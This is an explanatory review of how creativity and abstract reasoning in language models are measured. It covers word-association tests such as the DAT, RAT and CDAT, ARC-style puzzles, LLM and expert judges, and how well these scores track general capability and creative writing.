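# Creativity and Abstract Reasoning in AI Systems: How They Are Measured and How They Progress Compared with Task Performance

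## What do creativity, abstract reasoning and task performance mean here?

Psychologists have long studied creativity and abstract reasoning in people, and researchers now try to measure them in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Creativity means producing something that is new and suited to its purpose. Abstract reasoning means finding the general rule behind a few examples and applying it to a new case. Most tests of AI systems cover other things, such as exam questions and programming problems with a known answer, and scores on many of these tests have risen very fast. It is much less clear whether creativity and abstract reasoning have improved too, partly because researchers disagree about whether the existing tests measure them at all.

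Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to predict the next word in a text. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that internet text records the products of human thinking, such as political arguments and mathematical reasoning, so a model that gets better at predicting this text also gets better at imitating those products. This training doesn't score creativity or abstraction directly, so researchers have to look for both in what the model writes.

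### Creativity

A creative product is usually defined as one that is both original and effective. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger gave this definition its name in a 2012 article, *The Standard Definition of Creativity*. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, describes some version of it as by far the most common definition in the literature. Suppose the question is what to do with an empty bottle. "Keep water in it" is effective, but nobody would call it creative, and a random string of words is original but useless. "Roll out pastry with it" has at least some claim to being both original and effective.

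The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl is creative, even though Shakespeare had the idea first. Creativity is harder to judge in a language model, because its training text very probably included *Macbeth*, and a reader who sees only the finished comparison can't tell whether the model invented it or recalled it.

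Boden also distinguishes three ways in which new ideas come about.

- *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey described the heart as a pump; early atomic physicists pictured the atom as a solar system.
- *Exploratory* creativity works inside an accepted style or theory, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds things that its rules always allowed. A new sonnet is an example. Boden compares it to leaving the motorway for a small road that was on the map all along.
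- *Transformational* creativity changes the rules of the space. If all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, then benzene cannot be a ring. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was one, and so opened up the whole field of aromatic chemistry.

The boundary between exploring and transforming is unclear. Boden (2009) acknowledges in *Computer Models of Creativity* that any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. She adds that even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring. A system that never transforms a field may therefore still be creative in the same sense as most artists and scientists.

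In the same article, Boden expected combination to be the hardest of the three for computers. She argued that a program can easily put two ideas together, but choosing meaningful pairs requires vast knowledge of the world, which no AI system of the time had. Language models have since absorbed something like that knowledge from text, so her argument is now much weaker. When experimental psychologists study creativity, they nearly always study combination, and many of the tests that researchers now give to models are derived from theirs.

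Those tests can also be divided by the kind of thinking they measure, a distinction that goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford. *Divergent thinking* produces many different answers to an open question, such as uses for a bottle or ten nouns that are as unrelated to one another as possible. *Convergent thinking* finds the one answer that satisfies several constraints at once. In a standard item, the solver has to find a single word that goes with "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", which is "cheese". Although the item has one correct answer, psychologists count it as a test of creativity because the solver has to find a remote link between the words.

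With language models, it also matters whether one looks at a single answer or at many. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, use *point creativity* for the quality of one response and *distributional creativity* for the variety of a model's responses to the same prompt. They gave the ten-nouns task to a large set of models, 40 times at each setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, and 39 of its 40 lists contained the word "quasar". Any one of those lists looks inventive, but not to someone who has read all 40.

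A model may also give many different answers that are all ordinary, so *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight creativity tasks, scores novelty and diversity separately. Diversity matters when many people give the same model the same request, though someone who wants a single story idea need not care about it. The broader term *output diversity* covers differences among one model's answers as well as differences between models.

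### Abstract reasoning

A small puzzle from ConceptARC, a set of deliberately simple puzzles, shows what abstraction involves. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on this set. The solver sees a few demonstrations, each with an input and an output made of coloured cells. Suppose a strip of red, blue and green turns into a single blue cell, and a strip of green, yellow and red turns into a single yellow one. The solver must then give the output for a new strip of blue, red and yellow. The answer is red, because the rule is to keep the colour in the middle. To find the rule, the solver has to ignore which colours appear and attend only to their position.

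Two or three demonstrations never fully determine the rule, because some contorted rule about the order of the colours might fit them as well. The designers rely on people's shared preference for simple rules about objects, numbers or positions over complicated ones. A solver can therefore produce the right cell using the wrong rule, which is why Beger and colleagues distinguish *performance*, the observed score, from *competence*, the ability the score is meant to measure. ConceptARC is based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

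In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished *fluid* abilities, which depend very little on prior knowledge, from *crystallized* ones, which depend on it heavily. In people, fluid ability declines with age while crystallized ability grows, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025). The puzzle of the middle colour is meant to call on fluid ability. Naming the molecule that accepts the last electron in cellular respiration (oxygen) calls on crystallized knowledge, because the answer can't be worked out by reasoning alone.

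The two are harder to tell apart in a language model because nobody can be sure what its training text contained. A subtler difficulty is that a model may learn a general rule during training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that learned a general method for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. The method is a real abstraction, but the paper classes it as crystallized because it then stays fixed and does not adapt to new problems. Tests like ARC are meant to measure whether a solver can find rules on the spot.

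One way to keep a model from answering from memory is to change the material. In an ordinary letter puzzle, if "abc" becomes "abd", then "ijk" should become "ijl", and a model may have seen many such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, so the solver has to find the "next letter" in the new order. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of creativity benchmarks, uses the shuffled version as its measure of fluid ability.

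Fluid and crystallized scores can improve at different rates. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) rated models on ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence, each worth ten points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 8 for general knowledge, a crystallized ability, and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, a fluid one. GPT-5 (2025) scored 9 and 7. Nearly all the gain across these two abilities was in fluid reasoning, which also had far more room to improve. The scale is coarse, and newer models have since overtaken both.

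### From an ability to a score

Task performance means a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, breaks each one down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve primary-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, in which a program compares each final answer with the answer key. Strictly speaking, a score of 90% means only that nine in ten answers matched the key. *General capability* means what a model's scores on many such benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning have in common.

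Exact match is easy to apply and hard to dispute, and 81% of the benchmarks in the review used it at least in part. It fails when a task has many good answers. Two excellent short stories on the same theme may not share a single sentence, so there is no answer key to compare them with. Researchers then have three options, each with drawbacks.

Researchers can pay people to rate the answers, as 13% of the benchmarks did, but this is slow and expensive. They can also use a second language model, called an *LLM judge*, as 17% did. An LLM judge can rate thousands of answers in an afternoon, but its ratings may be too lenient or too severe, as a human examiner's can be, and may not match the preferences of the people it replaces. Beaty and colleagues use three judges and correct statistically for how severe each one is. Hou and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings.

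The remaining option is a formula. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, and a program computes it in such a way that words from similar contexts get similar lists. GloVe, a common set of embeddings, uses 300 numbers per word. One can treat each list as an arrow in a space of 300 dimensions and measure the angle between two arrows. The *cosine distance* between words with embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

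$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

where the fraction is the cosine of the angle. Arrows that point the same way have distance 0, and arrows at right angles have distance 1. "Cat" and "dog" lie close together, "cat" and "algebra" far apart. The usual score for the ten-nouns task is the average of this distance over pairs of words, times 100. Anyone can reproduce it, but it covers only the "original" half of the standard definition. Whether the words are any use for anything does not enter into it.

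### What changes a model's answers

A score applies only to the version of a model that was tested. Developers first train a *base model*, which only continues text. They then turn it into an assistant that answers questions through *post-training*, which is further training on instructions, human preferences or rewards. Nearly all chatbot users use a post-trained model, and most creativity studies test only post-trained models.

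*Thinking time* is the computation a model uses for intermediate reasoning before it answers. Developers usually limit it by setting a maximum number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When Beger and colleagues moved OpenAI's o3 model from its low to its medium setting, its accuracy on ConceptARC puzzles, presented as text and solved without tools, rose from 68% to 77%.

Chance also affects what a model writes. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The *sampling temperature* controls how closely the draw follows those probabilities. If the model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and its only rival 0.2, the odds are 4 to 1. At temperature 1 the software draws in those proportions. Temperature 2 replaces the odds with their square root, 2 to 1, so the rival turns up a third of the time. Temperature 0.5 squares them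 to 16 to 1, and at 0 the software always picks the more likely word. A higher temperature should therefore give more varied answers, and it does up to a point, but no ordinary setting will displace a word whose probability is high enough. Schapiro and colleagues found the word "justice" in all 40 of the lists that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced at temperature 2.

### Validity and correlation

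Kearns remarks that people who use a model to file their taxes care whether it can do mathematics, not how it does on GSM8K. *Validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its designers claim. Psychologists have worried about it since at least 1955, when Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. A benchmark can lose validity because its questions leaked into the training text or its answer key contains errors. In some studies, changing only the names in an arithmetic problem has shifted the scores. Only 53% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of validity, and creativity is harder to define than most of what those papers set out to measure.

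The usual evidence is a *correlation*, written $r$, which runs from −1 to 1. It is near 1 when models that score high on one test also score high on another, near 0 when one score doesn't help predict the other, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Schapiro and colleagues compared several creativity benchmarks with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that $r$ was 0.87 for a ranking of creative writing by users' votes and −0.59 for a benchmark of output diversity, on which models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro tended to do worse.

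A creativity or reasoning score raises two questions. Does the test measure the ability it is named after? Does that ability rise with general capability, or does it change independently?

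## Can creativity tests made for people measure a language model?

To measure how creative a language model is, researchers often start with tests that psychologists wrote for people. The tests are short, they come with human scores for comparison, and a model can take one in seconds. But the same score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. One way to find out is to check whether models with high scores also produce creative work outside the test.

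### Four tests

In the *Alternative Uses Task* (AUT), which goes back to Guilford, the test-taker sees the name of a common object, such as a brick, and has a few minutes to list as many uses for it as possible. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes the four usual scores. Fluency is the number of ideas, flexibility is the number of different categories they fall into, elaboration is the amount of detail, and originality is how novel and uncommon the ideas are. Someone who lists doorstop, paperweight and bookend has a fluency of three but perhaps a flexibility of only one, because all three uses depend on the brick's weight. Traditionally, at least two expert judges rate originality. OCSAI, a language model trained to do this, now gives ratings that correlate at 0.81 with human ratings.

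Fluency and elaboration scores lose much of their meaning when a chatbot takes the test. A chatbot lists as many uses as the prompt requests, while a person runs out of time or ideas. It also tends to write at length, whether or not the idea needs the detail. The AUT is decades old, so its standard objects and many published answers may well be in the training text. Schapiro and colleagues note that earlier researchers had observed such leakage.

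The *Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking* are a standardised set of open-ended tasks, some with words and some with pictures. In a verbal task, the test-taker imagines the consequences of an improbable event, such as people no longer needing sleep, and in a figural task, completes an unfinished drawing. Human raters again score the responses for qualities such as fluency, flexibility and originality. Domanti and colleagues list two comparisons in which GPT-4 took Torrance material, but each used only one task, so neither provides a full Torrance result.

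The "cottage", "swiss" and "cake" item comes from the *Remote Associates Test* (RAT). In another item, the words are "cream", "skate" and "water", and the answer is "ice". The score is the percentage of correct answers. On the 30 items that Schapiro and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 solved 28 and Meta's very small Llama 3.2 1B solved none. Several models solved 29, which leaves little room to tell the best ones apart.

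The *Divergent Association Task* (DAT), which Jay Olson and colleagues published in 2021, is the ten-nouns task. The nouns have to differ "in all meanings and uses of the words". University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, a news article about Olson's research, contrasts "galaxy", "velvet" and "hurricane" with "cat", "dog" and "hamster". Normally only the first seven valid nouns count, so up to three misspellings or proper names do no harm. For $n$ words with embeddings $\mathbf{w}_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}_n$, the score is

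$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(1 - \cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\right)$$

If three words have pairwise cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it includes each distance twice and comes to 4.8. With $n = 3$ there are six ordered pairs, so the result is 100 × 4.8 / 6 = 80, which is 100 times the average distance. The calculation is the same for seven nouns, which make 21 unordered pairs.

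The DAT has no time limit, and a program can score a hundred thousand lists without human raters. This is why the largest comparisons between people and models use it.

### Comparisons with people

The first comparisons were small, and their results conflicted. Domanti and colleagues list eight of them. In one, 42 psychology students gave more original answers on the AUT than GPT-3 did, though GPT-3's answers were more useful. In another, six chatbots did about as well as 100 people, though 9% of the people outperformed the chatbots.

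In a 2024 comparison that described GPT-4 as "robustly more creative", the model did better than 151 people on the AUT, the DAT and a task about the consequences of unlikely events. It kept its lead when both sides had given the same number of answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* points out that the size of this lead is best read as an upper limit, because the tests are older than the model and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the test items were in its training text. The result is mainly of historical interest, since developers have long since replaced GPT-4 and later comparisons involve far more people.

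*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with about 100,000 people on the DAT. People and models received the same instructions and were scored the same way. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, both had higher averages than the human sample. An earlier preprint of the study (2024) also varied GPT-4's temperature. At the highest of three settings, its average reached 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. The most creative people still did better than any of the models. According to the University of Toronto, their lead was clear in the top quarter of participants and larger in the top tenth.

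The second large comparison found no such advantage over the average person. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024 preprint, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) collected DAT answers from about 10,000 people on four continents and about 200,000 answers from various AI systems. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), a magazine article from the University of Hong Kong, where two of the researchers work, reports that people and models both averaged about 79. People ranged from about 35 to 95, and models only from 70 to 85. When the researchers drew 1,000 words at random from each group's answers, the human sample contained 577 different words on average and the model sample only 181.

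So AI beats most people in one headline result and ties with them in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from what each average includes. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues report results model by model, so a headline can be based on the best model at its best setting. Wang and colleagues' figure of 79 averages answers from many systems, including weaker ones that lower it. The human sample matters too. Schapiro and colleagues cite an older one with a mean of 78.4 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6.4. If those scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4's 85.6 would beat about 87% of that sample instead of 72%.

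Apart from the averages, the two studies largely agree. Models rarely produced a terrible list, but the best people produced better lists than the models did. Domanti and colleagues found a similar pattern on the AUT when they compared ChatGPT-4o with 81 psychology students. The chatbot was more original than the less creative students and less original than the more creative ones. They attribute its lead over the weaker students partly to motivation. This is plausible, because a chatbot doesn't get bored, whereas a bored student may write "cat, dog, hamster" and move on, which lowers the human average.

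The narrow range of model scores is hard to compare with the human range because each human list comes from a different person, while thousands of model lists may come from the same model. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, for example, requested 700 lists from each of 35 models to match the size of its human sample. Lists from one model would probably vary less than lists from 700 people. A closer match would be to compare one model's 700 lists with 700 lists from one person, or the 700 people's lists with one list from each of 700 different models.

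Both large comparisons also used older models, of GPT-4's generation, so the finding that highly creative people outscore models by a clear margin may no longer hold. In tests by Schapiro and colleagues, the models' averages ranged from 76.4 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 91.7 for GPT-5.4, about two standard deviations above the human mean of 78.4. Some people still score higher, and the best in Wang and colleagues' sample reached about 95.

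### High scores without creativity

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) tested whether a score as high as 91.7 requires creativity by drawing ten nouns at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and repeating the draw 500 times. No family of models scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature.

The choice of embeddings could have biased this comparison. GloVe, the standard choice for the DAT, can place rare words too far from everything else, which may inflate the score of a list of obscure nouns. Nakajima and colleagues therefore switched to Sentence-BERT, a newer set of embeddings that is less sensitive to word frequency, and the random nouns still scored higher. They also tried a second prompt that just told the models to maximise their DAT score. This raised the average for most model families, so knowing the name of the test seems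 to help a model do well on it.

Schapiro and colleagues wrote a short program that scores even higher. It starts with a random word from a list of about 42,000 nouns, then repeatedly adds the noun with the lowest average cosine similarity to the words already chosen, until the list is full. The program averaged 94.1 over 120 runs, compared with 81.1 for the 55 models and 78.4 for people. The human score uses GloVe embeddings alone, while the other two scores are averaged over three sets of embeddings. Nobody would call this program creative, since it works by looking up distances in a table.

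A defender of the DAT can reply that this is unfair because the program has access to the distances that determine the score, while people and language models do not, as Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues emphasise. They also asked the models for any ten words, without asking for different ones, and every model scored lower than it did with the DAT instructions. The models were therefore responding to the task and not just listing whatever nouns came first.

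This reply is fair but incomplete. The random nouns and the program don't show how a language model arrives at its list. Schapiro and colleagues suggest three possibilities. The model may have memorised a list of distant words, it may have learned something like their program during training, or it may have a general ability to connect remote ideas. Only the last should help it write a better story. The list looks the same in all three cases, so the DAT score alone can't show which is true.

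### Adding a cue word

Random nouns do well because the DAT scores only originality. Nakajima and colleagues tried to add the other half of the standard definition. In their *Conditional Divergent Association Task* (CDAT), the ten nouns must still differ from one another as much as possible, but each must also relate to a cue word. For the cue "rock", Schapiro and colleagues give this sample answer: stone, guitar, music, geology, cliff, mineral, foundation, cradle, concert, pebble. "Guitar" and "geology" are far apart but relate to different meanings of "rock". A random noun would usually relate to neither meaning.

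The CDAT scores novelty and appropriateness. Novelty is the ordinary DAT score of the list. Appropriateness measures how close the nouns are to the cue. It is the average of 100 × (1 + the cosine between noun and cue) over the first seven valid nouns. Nakajima and colleagues used 539 cues and compared each model's appropriateness with that of random nouns. A model passes if its nouns are closer to the cues on average and a statistical test shows that so large a difference would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. A passing model's final score is its novelty score.

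Random nouns can no longer get the top score, because they fall below the minimum for appropriateness. But every model in the study met that minimum at every temperature, and above it only novelty counts. A model that drifts as far from the cues as the rule allows therefore scores higher than one that keeps close to them. This may help explain why smaller, cheaper models generally did better on the CDAT than larger ones, whose words were more appropriate and less novel. Nakajima and colleagues also plot novelty against appropriateness to show the trade-off, and they acknowledge that nobody knows where the minimum should be.

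The comparison with people uses only 99 lists from 11 people. Smaller models were closer to these people in novelty, and many of the larger models stayed closer to the cue than the people did. If people are the standard, some advanced models may be too literal, but such a small sample is only weak evidence of this.

### What the scores predict

Even in people, there is only weak evidence that these tests predict creative achievement. Schapiro and colleagues trace that evidence from the DAT to the AUT, and from the AUT to achievement. The DAT correlates with the AUT at between 0.32 and 0.51, depending on the sample. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, put the correlation between the AUT and people's own reports of their creative achievements at 0.17 and 0.22, and another paper found almost none. A correlation of 0.22 means that AUT scores account for about 5% (0.22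 squared) of the differences in reported achievement. If the DAT were related to achievement only through the AUT, its correlation with achievement would be about 0.11 at most. Olson and his colleagues never claimed that a list of ten nouns could identify exceptional creative talent, but headlines about creative AI tend to leave this out.

A test that gives weak results in people may work better or worse in language models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues made a first attempt to check this. They had GPT-3, GPT-4 and a small open model called Vicuna write haikus, film synopses and very short stories, and scored the texts by the semantic distance between their parts. GPT-4 beat GPT-3 on all three, as it had on the DAT, and the researchers took this as support for the DAT. But they compared only three models, and human haikus and synopses scored higher than GPT-4's, although GPT-4 had beaten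 the average person on the DAT.

Schapiro and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They gave 55 post-trained models from ten developers the DAT, the CDAT, the RAT and a newer test called PACE, in which a model writes chains of 20 words, each associated with the one before. They then compared the scores with seven benchmarks covering four kinds of creative achievement:

- creative writing (three benchmarks, one scored by users' votes and two by LLM judges);
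- output diversity (two benchmarks);
- combinatorial creativity, which involves blending unrelated concepts into new ones (one benchmark);
- scientific ideation, which means proposing research ideas from a keyword (one benchmark).

For each pair of test and benchmark, they calculated two numbers. *Validity* is the plain correlation between test and benchmark scores. It can be high just because models that are better at nearly everything tend to do well on both. *Specificity* is meant to remove that effect. To calculate it, the researchers predicted each model's benchmark score from its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which they used as a measure of general capability. Suppose a model's predicted writing score is 1,350 and its actual score is 1,400. General capability doesn't explain the extra 50 points. Specificity is the correlation between models' test scores and these differences between actual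 and predicted benchmark scores.

There is a limit to how specific a valid test can be. If $v$ is the test's validity, $s$ its specificity and $R$ the correlation between the benchmark and capability, then

$$|s| \le v\sqrt{1-R^2} + |R|\sqrt{1-v^2}$$

For the writing benchmark that uses users' votes, $R$ is 0.87. A perfectly valid test has $v = 1$, so the second term vanishes and the limit is $\sqrt{1 - 0.87^2} = \sqrt{0.243} \approx 0.49$. The limit is this low because a test that predicts the users' ranking perfectly must also predict the part that capability explains, which adds nothing to specificity. A test that measured only the remaining part would have a specificity of 1 but a validity of 0.49. No test can come close to 1 on both, so a moderate specificity on this benchmark is a better result than it looks.

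The table gives validity first and specificity second. An asterisk marks a correlation that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.05).

| Benchmark | DAT | PACE | RAT | CDAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creative writing (users' votes) | 0.49\* / 0.39\* | 0.71\* / 0.41\* | 0.62\* / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 0.76\* / 0.53\* | 0.71\* / 0.30 | 0.44\* / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
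| Creative writing (Mazur) | 0.61\* / 0.68\* | 0.76\* / 0.52\* | 0.51\* / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.39 |
| Output diversity (Hivemind) | 0.30 / −0.01 | −0.05 / 0.07 | −0.24 / −0.12 | 0.25 / 0.31 |
| Output diversity (NoveltyBench) | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.17 | −0.02 / −0.01 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Combinatorial creativity (Kombine) | 0.69\* / 0.32 | 0.70\* / 0.22 | 0.58\* / 0.14 | −0.06 / −0.26 |
| Scientific ideation (LiveIdeaBench) | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.44\* / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.05 / −0.04 |

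The RAT mostly tracks general capability, so a high score adds little information about a model's creativity beyond its exam results. The test's largest correlation with creative writing falls from 0.62 to 0.15 after controlling for capability. This makes sense, since a model needs a wide vocabulary and a good knowledge of set phrases to find "ice", and bigger and better-trained models have these anyway.

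The DAT does better, at least for writing. It is the only test with significant validity and specificity on all three writing benchmarks, which is surprising because a simple lookup program can beat the task. But the figures in the table average over three sets of embeddings. With GloVe alone, the usual choice for the DAT, specificity is significant on only one of the three writing benchmarks, and that benchmark has the smallest sample, with 21 models. The DAT probably measures something about writing that capability misses, but it is too imprecise to rank two models as writers.

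The CDAT follows the definition of creativity more closely than the DAT does, but it doesn't significantly predict any of the seven benchmarks. Its appropriateness score, which the test uses only to decide whether a model passes, does better on its own, correlating at 0.50 with the users' ranking of creative writing and at 0.33 after the correction for capability. Staying close to the cue seems to matter more than moving away from it for the kind of writing that users vote for.

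No test significantly predicts output diversity. The samples are small, at 21 to 27 models, so a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed. Even so, the DAT's corrected correlations with the two diversity benchmarks are −0.01 and 0.08, which is surprisingly low for a test that consists of naming different things.

The DAT formula compares words only within a list, so writing nearly the same list again doesn't lower a model's score. GPT-5.4 came first of the 55 models on the DAT, though it used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists and only 98 different words among its 400. Command R+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, came fourteenth but used 351 different words, and its most common word, "galaxy", appeared in just seven lists. Post-training may contribute to this split between score and variety, since it raised average DAT scores while narrowing the vocabulary in the five base models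 that Schapiro and colleagues checked.

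## Who or what can judge the creativity of a model's writing and ideas?

Tests such as the DAT measure creativity indirectly, through lists of words. Researchers can also collect a model's finished work, such as stories, jokes, metaphors or advertising ideas, and have it judged. This avoids the question of whether a test predicts creative work, but it makes the result depend on the judge. Judges may be experts, ordinary readers, formulas or other language models, and their judgments of the same text often differ.

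### Expert panels

Psychologists usually judge the creativity of finished works with the *consensual assessment technique*, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Several people who know the field, such as poets for poems, independently rate a set of works. They are given no definition of creativity, and they compare the works with one another instead of with an outside standard. If their ratings agree, researchers use each work's average rating as its creativity score.

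The technique therefore depends on agreement, which researchers often express as *kappa*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judges agree and $p_c$ is how often they would agree by chance. Two judges who toss coins to pick the better of two stories agree half the time. If real judges agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and others instead gave experts the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a new set of 14 yes-or-no questions about a short story. Stories by professional writers passed far more of them than stories by the models of the time. Explicit questions don't guarantee agreement, however. Hou and colleagues reused five of them and reported a kappa of 0.66 for whether the theme and content are original, but only 0.40 for whether the thought is.

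The models in that study are long out of date, and later work complicates its result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes in creative writing. These experts and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The experts then read unlabelled pairs of human and AI passages, excluding their own work, and chose the better-written passage in each pair. Another 516 college-educated readers did the same.

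When the models were given only instructions and examples, the experts clearly preferred the human passages and the general readers slightly preferred the AI ones. The paper gives odds ratios of 0.13 for the experts and 1.82 for the general readers, and describes the experts' preference as up to eightfold. These figures make the preferences sound stronger than they were. Every win for the AI is also a loss for the human writer, so each ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, and odds of 0.36 to 1 mean that the experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The general readers chose it about 57% of the time.

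The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means they trained it further, on the complete works of 30 authors, one author at a time. After that, the experts chose the AI passage 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar comparison in which each group decided by majority vote. In that comparison, the gap between experts and general readers shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after fine-tuning.

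One possible reason is that fine-tuning removed habits that trained readers recognise and dislike. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary prompting and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts liked a passage less the more strongly the detector rated it as AI-written, while general readers didn't mind. Clichés and similar features of style accounted for only 16% of this effect.

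The general readers also barely agreed with one another, with a kappa for writing quality of 0.08 under ordinary prompting, compared with 0.41 for the experts. A 57% preference for AI text is therefore an average over people with very different tastes. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models each reader's verdict as a weighted sum of features of the text, and finds a group, mostly lay readers, who value readability and a rich vocabulary. Headlines about AI fiction need to mention who the readers were, because in the earlier studies the paper surveys, average readers placed AI writing above that of top writers in one study, while literary experts placed it below that of professionals in another.

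These results don't show that the fine-tuned model was more creative than the writers. The prompts specified the content in detail, and the readers judged writing quality and closeness to the author's style. Both are part of what makes fiction good, but a model can imitate Rushdie convincingly without creating a new voice.

### Votes on pairs of ideas

Choosing between two texts has an advantage over using a rating scale, because judges don't have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), who work at the company Springboards.ai, used such choices in *Creativity Benchmark* to rank 16 models on marketing ideas. The models wrote observations and campaign ideas of at most 50 words each for 100 brands. Then 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy cast 11,012 votes between pairs of unlabelled answers. As in the consensual assessment technique, the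 voters had no scoring guide.

A *Bradley-Terry model* turns votes like these into a ranking. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and chooses the strengths that best fit the votes, on the assumption that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The formula depends only on the difference between two models' strengths. DeepSeek Chat had the highest score, 0.18, and the lowest score was −0.27, a gap of 0.45. Since $e^{-0.45}$ is about 0.64, the best model would beat the worst in 1 / 1.64, or 61%, of comparisons, whereas two equal models would each win 50%. This is a small gap for a group that included GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, and much stronger systems from 2025.

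Win rates near 50% can mean that all the models are about equally creative, or that voters disagree about which is better. If half the voters always prefer one model and the other half always prefer its rival, the two tie, although no voter finds them equal. The data show signs of such disagreement, since voters in the United States favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in Britain and Australia. The benchmark also contains no ideas written by people, so it can't show whether any model matches a good copywriter.

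Bhat and colleagues also gave the models Torrance-style tasks and had an LLM judge score the responses. Originality scores correlated with the professionals' ranking at 0.33 on a task about new uses and improvements for familiar things, and at 0.13 on a task about improbable situations. With only 16 models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The classic tests seem to predict success in advertising as poorly as they predict output diversity.

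### Rare word sequences

Reading 11,012 pairs takes a lot of people, but a program can check one aspect of creativity, the novelty of the wording. It looks up a text's *n-grams*, or sequences of *n* words, in a huge collection of existing text. The *Creativity Index* is the share of words in a text that belong to sequences found nowhere in the collection, averaged over several sequence lengths.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, used a related measure, *perplexity*. Suppose "cold as" occurs 1,000 times in the collection and "ice" comes next in 200 of them. "Ice" then has a probability of 0.2. For a phrase of $N$ words with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the perplexity is

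$$\left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

Rarer wording gives a higher perplexity. If every word has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5, and if every word has a probability of 0.01, it is 100.

The researchers compared this with the opinions of 26 professional writers. The writers read passages from *New Yorker* fiction and AI-generated passages with similar content. For each marked expression, they noted whether it made sense on its own, whether it fitted the passage and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if all three were true, which closely follows the standard definition.

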